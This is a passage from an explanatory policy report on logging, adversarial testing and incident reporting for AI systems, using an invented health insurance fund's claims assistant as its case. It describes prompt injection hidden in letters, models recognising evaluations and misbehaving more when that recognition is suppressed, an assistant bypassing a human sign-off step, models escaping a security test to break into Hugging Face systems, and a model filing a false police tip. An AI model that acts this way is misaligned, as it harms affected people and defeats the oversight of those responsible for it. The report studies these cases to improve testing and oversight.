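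Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The fund may log conversations to monitor the assistant and investigate errors. It would need a separate justification to let the vendor train a new model on the logs, or to search them for patients who are likely to be expensive.

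Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should process only the personal data it needs, is harder to reconcile with logging. An investigator often needs a detail that nobody expected to matter, such as the position of one sentence in a long letter, but the fund must be able to justify each kind of data when it starts recording it. The risk analysis behind the logging system can partly justify what is recorded, but it can't justify keeping everything because it might be needed later.

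Keeping logs can also conflict with the right to erasure. IAPP's *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* warns that personal data in logs can make it harder for people to use their rights of access, correction, erasure and objection. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure while a legal duty requires it to keep the data, or while it needs the data for legal claims. The fund could therefore normally refuse to erase the log of a claim during the first six months. After that, it would have to show why it still needs the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has been writing guidelines with the European Commission on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that the final version could come by the end of the year.

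### Ways to protect the people in the logs

The fund can reduce the personal data in its logs before anyone reads them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, concern the collection of training data, but two of their suggestions also suit logs: filtering out unneeded categories of data and replacing identifying details with pseudonyms. The fund could remove bank details and swap a patient's name for a code, though a letter describing a rare disease may still identify the patient. It should keep the medical content of a disputed claim, because an investigator needs it to tell whether the refusal was justified.

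Redacting an entry in a hash chain would look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing the encrypted content outside the chain. The chain holds only the content's fingerprint and basic details, such as the time and the tool used. The fund could then delete a patient's text without breaking the chain, and an auditor would still see that an entry had existed. If a patient's date of birth was wrong, the fund could add a correcting entry and leave the original as evidence of what the assistant had received.

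The same design gives each event its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. But the system derives these keys from a shared key for each batch of events, so a court or authority that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. Destroying an event's key does not erase its text either, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the destroyed key. To erase the text, the fund would have to delete the encrypted text, including any backups.

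Role-based access limits what each person can open. A vendor engineer might see error rates and pseudonymised entries, while a case handler might see only their assigned claims. An internal investigator could open full conversations after stating a reason, which the system would record.

### Who may demand the logs

The right to see logs depends on who is asking:

| Who asks | Legal basis | What they should receive |
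|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | The provider must give access to logs under its control on a reasoned request; the deployer must cooperate with the authority | The entries requested, with the means to read and verify them |
| Provider | The deployer must report risks and serious incidents, and pass on relevant monitoring information; wider access depends on the contract | Pseudonymised entries that allow it to reproduce the fault |
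| Court | National rules on evidence | Entries about the disputed decision |
| Affected person | The GDPR right of access to one's own personal data | Their own conversation and other data about them |

If a provider is based outside the EU, its representative in the EU must also be able to give the authorities access. Under the EUR-Lex text, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises many systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The fund's vendor uses another company's model, so a request for access would normally come from the national authority.

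In practice, affected people have the weakest position. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but gives those people no general right to its logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but a way for people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. The sample was not representative, and systems may have controls that their documents omit. Still, an organisation can have a complete technical record while the person it concerns has no way to identify the relevant action or ask for a correction.

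Shi and DiFranzo recommend different extracts for different readers, all linked to the same action identifier and source record. For a disputed refusal, the fund could give the patient the pages the assistant read, the draft, the handler's decision and the rule applied, and leave out other patients' data and the vendor's security details. But if the fund alone chooses the entries, it could omit an awkward one, and the others would still pass the hash-chain check. A court-appointed expert should receive a list of every entry with the disputed claim's number, compare it with the mailing service's and claims system's records, and choose which entries to open. The refusal letter should also include this number so the patient can say which records they want.

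## Adversarial challenge testing and what a pass shows

A log records a failure only after it has happened, and by then a patient at the invented fund may already have gone without treatment. A challenge test is meant to expose the fault earlier. The practice draws on the "effective challenge" that US bank supervisors recommend and on the simulated attacks that security specialists run on computer networks. These two older practices find different faults.

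### Effective challenge in banking

Banks rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to address the risks of these models. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve circulated as letter SR 11-7, made effective challenge a guiding principle. It defined the term as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and produce appropriate changes.

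According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. At the invented fund, a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the assistant by March would have poor incentives. A lawyer who knows nothing about language models might miss technical faults. A skilled engineer would have no influence if nobody had to respond to their report.

The guidance also explained why a bank shouldn't leave the job to a model's users, who are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. The fund's case handlers would soon complain about drafts that lead to appeals, because appeals create more work for them, but they would have less reason to question a wrongful refusal that the patient accepts without appealing.

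On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which should come from people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not following it, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, so it would not cover a US bank's use of something like the fund's assistant.

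Supervisors have started to fill this gap. In its bulletin on the new guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In November, following an executive order, it published a framework for its examiners on such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework's sixteen components include testing and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). But as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks. Effective challenge is therefore influential in American banking, but it is not a minimum duty for chatbots and agents.

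Effective challenge covers the whole case for using a model, including its assumptions, its data and whether the model suits the job. A reviewer at the fund might ask why anyone expected the assistant to cope with long scanned letters, and might conclude that it shouldn't draft refusals from them at all. A security tester would take the assistant as it is and try to make it misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction to the model in a letter. The reviewer could easily miss that attack, while the tester could report that the assistant resists every attack even though it reads only ten pages of a long letter.

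### One test cycle at the invented fund

**Scope.** The fund and its vendor record which release of the assistant they are testing, which model it runs on, which tools it can use and what counts as a failure. They test the complete assistant, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it can send letters. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) suggests that providers publish which functions their tests cover, which interactions they have not yet tested, and a schedule for testing the rest.

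The team lists who might want the assistant to fail. A clinic might want the fund to pay for treatment that its rules exclude, and a thief might want medical records. The team also lists ordinary pressures that involve no attacker, such as poor scans, a backlog that tempts handlers to approve drafts unread, or a patient writing in a second language. These pressures probably cause most failures at a health insurer, but security specialists could easily leave them out.

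**Test cases.** For each case, the team writes down the input, the behaviour it expects and the severity of a failure before running anything, since it's tempting to excuse a strange answer after seeing it. Good sources of cases include past incidents, refusals that patients overturned on appeal, and the hazards in the vendor's risk analysis. The forty refusals that ignored the later pages of a letter would supply several cases.

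Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run per case isn't enough. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a single run has a 5% chance of catching it, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance. The team tests a copy of the assistant with a dummy mailing service, so that no test letter reaches a patient. The copy keeps the same kind of log as the live assistant, so the team can trace each failure to a step.

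Two case handlers grade the difficult answers separately against written criteria. Frequent disagreement suggests that the criteria are vague, and the team should rewrite them before concluding that the assistant performed badly. Software can grade the simpler answers while people check a sample of its grades.

To fix a failure found in testing, the vendor may change the assistant's instructions or ask for a different model, but limiting what the assistant can do is often more reliable. If a hidden instruction got the assistant to send a file to a stranger, the vendor could restrict the mailing tool to addresses in the membership register. The model might still try to follow such an instruction, but the tool could no longer send the file to an outsider.

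After a repair, the team reruns the failed cases and tries new variants of them, because the repair may work only for the exact wording that exposed the fault. It also reruns some cases that the assistant passed earlier, in case the repair broke something else. A named manager then decides whether the assistant may go live and records the faults that remain.

### Tests for value-sensitive uses

In value-sensitive uses, graders may not agree on one correct answer. They can still check whether the assistant treats similar cases alike and changes its answer only for good reasons.

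To test whether wording affects the assistant's decisions, the team rewrites the doctor's letter in plainer language, or rewrites the patient's message as someone with little schooling might put it. The medical facts stay the same, so the proposed decision should too. Because the assistant's answers vary anyway, the team first runs the unaltered claim many times. If the assistant proposes refusal in 4 of 50 unaltered runs, 5 in 50 for the reworded version would be unremarkable, but 20 in 50 would be strong evidence that the wording affects the outcome.

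In the persistent-user test, a tester presses the assistant over twenty messages with flattery, anger or claims of urgency, but supplies no new facts. In a second version, the tester presses in the same way and then mentions a relevant medical test result. The assistant should hold its position in the first version and reconsider in the second. A team that ran only the first version might reward an assistant for refusing to reconsider, which is bad for patients who are right.

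To test for bias, the team changes the patient's name, sex, age, nationality or address and leaves the rest of the file alone. A foreign surname should never matter, but some details can be medically relevant. Age, for example, may properly affect whether an operation is worth its risks. Doctors therefore have to decide for each treatment which details may change the outcome, and they should do so before seeing any results. The team needs many pairs of claims, because a small bias could look like random variation in any one pair.

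Some challenge tests give the assistant conflicting instructions. In one, the fund tells the assistant to keep its answers short and not to encourage needless appeals, and a patient whose claim the fund has refused asks what they can do now. The assistant should explain the right to appeal, because an instruction about style can't override a legal right. In others, the coverage rules conflict with a doctor's note that the matter is urgent, or with text in an attachment that poses as an order from the fund. To grade these tests, the fund has to rank its own instructions. It may discover that it has never done so, which would be a fault in its policy that changing the model couldn't fix.

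An assistant that refused every claim would pass all the consistency tests, so the team also needs test cases with agreed answers, including claims the fund clearly should pay.

### What current rules demand

Once it applies, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they should withstand errors, faults and attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to fool the model. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 15 does not specify a number of tests or a pass mark. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but largely leaves the choice of thresholds to the provider.

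This leaves room for weak testing. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. Article 15 of the Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may help. But Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set meaningful thresholds for every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for test methods and separate sector standards for thresholds.

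The EU AI Act's *Article 55* explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, these developers have had to conduct and document this testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that the testing can be done internally or by independent external testers, as appropriate. If the fund's assistant runs on such a model, the developer will have tested the model for large-scale dangers, but those tests show very little about how the assistant handles a claim for knee surgery.

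The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for the financial sector since January 2025, requires the most realistic tests. Authorities select the firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the live systems behind the firm's critical functions for at least twelve weeks, without the knowledge of the staff who defend those systems. The firm must then send the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the problems. There is no pass mark, and the authority's certificate confirms only that the test met the requirements. DORA isn't specific to AI, so a test includes an AI assistant only if it supports one of the functions in scope. The invented fund is probably exempt from DORA, because the law covers commercial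 insurers and not statutory social security.

China has chosen numbers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official registration of generative AI services that can shape public opinion. It lists 31 safety risks, which range from subversion of state power to discrimination, privacy violations and, for services such as medical information, gross inaccuracy. Its main tests use three banks of questions:

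| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum drawn for a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark is one of the standard's main requirements. The sizes of the question banks and the two refusal marks come from an appendix of reference methods. Providers following the appendix must also update the banks at least once a month.

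Pairing the two refusal tests is useful because it catches a model that seems safe only because it refuses everything. But a model can reach the 90% mark without handling every risk well. The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the others, such as endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 20 make up 1%, so a model could fail every question about endangering someone's health and still score 99%.

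Of these rules, only the Chinese standard lets an outsider check a result against a fixed number. However, it tests mostly for content that the state wants to suppress or control, and a provider can prepare specifically to meet that number. DORA's tests are much harder to prepare for, but they are expensive and their findings are hard to compare between firms.

### How many clean tests are enough

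Suppose the fund draws 300 conversations at random from real use and experts find no failure in any of them. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one random conversation is free of failure is 1 − p, so the chance that all n conversations in a sample are free of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

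If all 300 tests are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, or 2,000 of the fund's 200,000 conversations a month. The true rate may be far lower, but an assistant that failed in 2,000 conversations a month would still produce a clean sample of 300 about one time in twenty. The table shows the bounds for larger clean samples and how long grading them would take at five minutes a conversation.

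| Clean random tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failing conversations a month, at most | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 250 hours |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

If the fund could tolerate only ten failures a month, it would need about 60,000 tests without a failure. Grading them would take one person about three years. The fund could instead review 2,000 real conversations a month, but it would need thirty months without a failure or a significant change to the assistant, and the model would almost certainly change sooner. Testing alone can't provide enough assurance against very rare and serious failures, so the fund also has to limit the damage a failure can do, for example by having a person decide every refusal.

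One failure in n random tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 would be consistent with up to roughly 3,200 failures a month. Once the vendor has repaired the fault, the fund needs a new sample to get back to 3/n rather than a rerun of the same 300 conversations, because the vendor has now adjusted the assistant to suit them.

Failures could also be much more common in a small group of dangerous cases than the overall bound suggests. Suppose 2% of conversations, or 4,000 a month, concern urgent treatment. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them. If all six passed, the upper bound on the failure rate for urgent cases would be 39%, or nearly 1,600 failures a month. (This figure comes from the full formula because 3/n is too rough for so few tests.) The fund should therefore sample urgent claims separately and run at least several hundred tests on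 them.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. Running one claim 300 times gives a bound for that claim only. Simulated patients are weaker evidence than real conversations because the people who write the simulations may not imagine how a frightened or confused patient writes.

### Why attack tests give no failure rate

Attack testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. If 50 of 500 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the assistant fails in 10% of ordinary conversations, since few patients behave like attackers. If all 500 fail, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6%, but that figure would be meaningless because the testers didn't draw their attacks at random from those that real adversaries will use. Nobody could, since some of those attacks don't exist yet, and a more skilled team might quickly find an attack that works.

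Real attackers also adapt. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts and share whatever works with others.

Randomly selecting test questions from a bank doesn't make them a random sample of real use if the bank isn't one. The Chinese standard draws its 1,000 questions at random from its bank, so the result can be used to estimate performance on the rest of the bank, but not the share of bad answers that users will receive.

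Attack tests are better than random tests at finding weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the fund may need to act on it even if random tests would have taken years to find it. When every attack fails, a useful report states who tried, for how long, with what access and which kinds of attack they used. A failed attempt by two experts who spent a month with full access to the assistant's design is much better evidence of security than the failure of 10,000 automated prompts from an old public list. The fund should report random tests and attack tests separately, because a combined pass rate would depend on how many easy cases someone had included.

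### How a pass can mislead

**The developer knew the questions.** A model can learn to answer a particular test without improving elsewhere. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to optimise a model, then testing it again. This is a reasonable way to repair faults, but if the provider also used those questions for its final assessment, the score would show very little. The invented fund could give its vendor two thirds of its test cases for repairs and keep the rest secret for acceptance tests.

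Keeping test cases secret may not be enough. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six AI providers whose customers partly relied on published test scores. When evaluators withheld the questions and their weighting, the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on most tests but widened on a few. The researchers chose many of the simulation's rules and offer the result as a hypothesis, but it is plausible because a secret test can still measure the wrong things. If the fund's hidden cases are mostly about membership cards, a high score doesn't show that the system will serve a patient who needs surgery well.

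**The developer reported its best attempt.** In the same simulation, each provider published its best score so far, a rule Dave and colleagues included to reflect how firms report. If a poor system has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that can try ten times and show only the best result has an 89% chance of showing a pass. The fund should agree the number of attempts in advance and ask to see all the results.

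**The grader made mistakes.** Organisations often use one language model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested several such graders and found that changing the style of harmful answers could raise the share a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. If the fund's grader catches only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean tests still allow a failure rate of 2%, or 4,000 conversations a month. The fund can estimate how many failures its grader misses by including answers that its experts already know are wrong.

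**The model may have recognised the test.** In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But in an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often.

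By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to obstruct outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research examined early versions of that model and found no major misconduct. But the model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Newer models have replaced all of these models, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be worse at recognising tests.

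The fund can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real claims with the names changed, rather than tidy invented letters from "Patient A", and by sending them through the usual channel at the usual times. It can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its logged behaviour in live use. If the assistant offers appeals information in 99% of test refusals but only 80% of real ones, the tests are not measuring what patients experience.

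A pass covers only the version the team tested, but the certificate on the fund's website will look just as valid after the vendor replaces the model.

### When to test again

Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers write the rule for retesting in advance, which makes it harder to argue later that an update was too small to require it. They acknowledge that repeating the full evaluation each time can be prohibitively expensive. They suggest that standards distinguish between what an organisation can monitor continuously, what needs structured tests at intervals, and which changes need a formal reassessment.

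At the invented fund, software could watch the refusal rate for each treatment every day. Each quarter, experts could grade a fresh random sample. A larger set of tests would follow any of these changes:

- a new model, or a new version of the current one;
- a new tool or wider permissions;
- a new group of patients or type of treatment;
- a major change in the coverage rules;
- an incident, or a newly published kind of attack that could work on the assistant.

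The fund can apply the first two triggers only if it knows about the changes, so its contract should require the vendor to announce them. The Chinese standard similarly requires providers to have a mechanism for repeating their internal safety assessment after important updates. Testing only at DORA's three-year interval would be far too infrequent for an assistant whose model changes several times a year.

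### Who should test, and who pays

The vendor can test most cheaply because it knows the assistant's design, can repair faults immediately, and can test the common parts once for all its customers. But it has a financial interest in a pass, and it knows the fund's coverage rules and patients less well than the fund does. The fund's doctors and case handlers are better placed to write the value-sensitive cases, but they lack the skills to attack the system. After relying on the assistant for a year, they also may not want to hear that it is unsafe.

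Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require adversarial testing by teams organisationally independent of the developers, with their findings going into a process for corrective action. US guidance has moved in the other direction. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that greater separation from development strengthens the incentive to challenge a model, but the Federal Reserve now puts the rigour of a review above how a bank organises it. Both positions have some merit. An independent team that lacks access or expertise can produce a worthless report. But a minimum duty probably has to include some independence, because regulators can check it from an organisation chart, while rigour is much harder to see from outside.

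Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence either. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluations, covering access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when evaluators should step aside. Under DORA, a firm may use its own testers if the authority approves, but it must use external ones for every third test, and the largest banks must always use external testers. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

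Cost is the more serious objection for small organisations. A rural clinic that uses an AI system to sort patients by urgency may have no one who can design a test, and an outside security team could cost more than the software. A regulator could reply that the clinic can rely on the vendor's attack tests, if it may read the full results, and have a doctor and a nurse grade 300 random cases, which would take each of them about 25 hours. The clinic would still have only a rough bound on the error rate, and it might miss faults that affect a small group of patients. Clinics that use the same system in much the same way could pool their cases.

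For the invented fund, the cost is easier to justify. The vendor could run the routine tests after each update, the fund's own staff could write and grade the value-sensitive cases, and an outside team could attack the complete assistant once a year. The outside team should report to someone at the fund who can take the assistant offline. If it reported only to the vendor, the vendor could put off dealing with a serious finding until after its next product launch.

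## Which events must be reported, and how fast

Some faults get past every test and reach patients. A reporting duty determines which of these an authority hears about, and how soon. A rule such as "Report serious incidents within 15 days" combines five choices: the kind of event, the amount of harm, the link between the harm and the AI system, who must tell whom, and what starts the 15-day period. A law with a very short deadline can still produce almost no reports if it sets a very high threshold of harm.

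### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* page reproduces, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
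- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" means the rule also covers systems that only advise people. If the hypothetical fund's assistant proposes a refusal, a handler signs it and the patient goes untreated, the handler's signature alone doesn't rule out the assistant as an indirect cause.

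*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider without all the facts may file an incomplete report first.

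The start of the 15-day period is open to argument. A hospital admission is a serious incident only if the AI system led to it, so a provider could claim that it wasn't "aware" of one until its engineers had confirmed the cause. On that reading, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. A careful provider would count from the day it knew of the harm and had some reason to suspect its system.

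After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Replacing the model, for example, might fix the fault but also destroy evidence of its cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

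Article 73 also limits double reporting. The AI Act requires providers of AI medical devices, and providers of Annex III systems with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

The European Commission had to issue guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September, almost two months late, and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version seems to have followed by December 2026.

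### Whether Article 73 already applies

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to yet, because the Section 1 rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The regulation's treatment of machinery also suggests that legislators saw incident reporting as part of the high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalents of Article 73 and other high-risk duties into the machinery rules by August 2028, so that they start alongside the high-risk rules for other regulated products.

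A regulator could reply that the legislators could easily have postponed Article 73 by name, and didn't. Even so, Article 26, which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately and then the authorities, is among the postponed provisions. Until it applies, a provider may never hear about an incident unless its contract requires the deployer to report it.

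### Duties on the largest developers

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act doesn't specify a number of days.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets specific reporting deadlines. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. They commit to an initial report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within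 60 days after that.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind "frontier developers", organisations that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws require reports of "critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* page lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury;
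- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definitions largely match those in SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in part. "Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a model's bad medical advice seriously injured 60 people, the harm would meet the casualty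 threshold but probably not arise in any of these ways.

The two states differ most on speed. California allows 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls a marked departure. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* page, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal determination.

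| | AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Binding, but probably without practical effect until December 2027 | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Binding | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Event and harm | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Essentially the same as California |
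| Link to the AI | Direct or indirect; reasonable likelihood is enough | Direct or indirect; reasonable likelihood is enough | Incident concerns the developer's own frontier model | Same as California |
| Who reports | Provider of the high-risk system | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
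| What starts the clock | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Determination or reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |

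In both states, the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable authority. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law), so the state could ask for more information without a new statute.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) describes a patchwork of laws on other subjects. Listed companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the test did not cause a data breach, affect investors or harm consumers.

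### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its definitions are based on what an agent does, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

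A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

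A control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without breaching computer security.

Suppose a letter at the invented fund contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant obeys it by emailing a patient's file to a stranger. This would be a cybersecurity incident, not primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed the action. If the assistant bypassed the sign-off step on its own and sent a refusal that no handler had approved, that would be a control incident, even if the refusal was correct. A blocked attempt to bypass the step could be a near miss.

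The forty refusals based on half-read letters don't meet the federal definitions, because the assistant did its assigned job within its permissions, though badly. A reporting law that relied on those definitions would cover agents that exceed their authority but miss errors like these, which are probably more common in a benefits office. The AI Act has roughly the opposite weakness, since it doesn't require a report when an agent escapes control unless one of the four listed harms follows.

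### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a security test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the EU's AI Office. California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

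The Californian result follows from the table because nobody reported a death or injury, or damage approaching $1 billion. A 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the event never qualifies for reporting. New York's law was not yet in force, but its near-identical definition would probably have led to the same result.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. The wording of the rules helps explain the disagreement. Article 3(49) does not list break-ins at technology companies, so a break-in would have to qualify under a category that is listed, such as serious harm to property. The code of practice does cover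 serious cybersecurity breaches, but that commitment is voluntary.

The notification gave the Commission a starting point for questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in mid-October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the law had set a lower reporting threshold, the authorities would have received some of this information without asking.

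### The false tip to Philadelphia police

People often confuse the date an incident occurs, the date the responsible organisation detects it, and the date that organisation notifies those affected. These dates differed in a case that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

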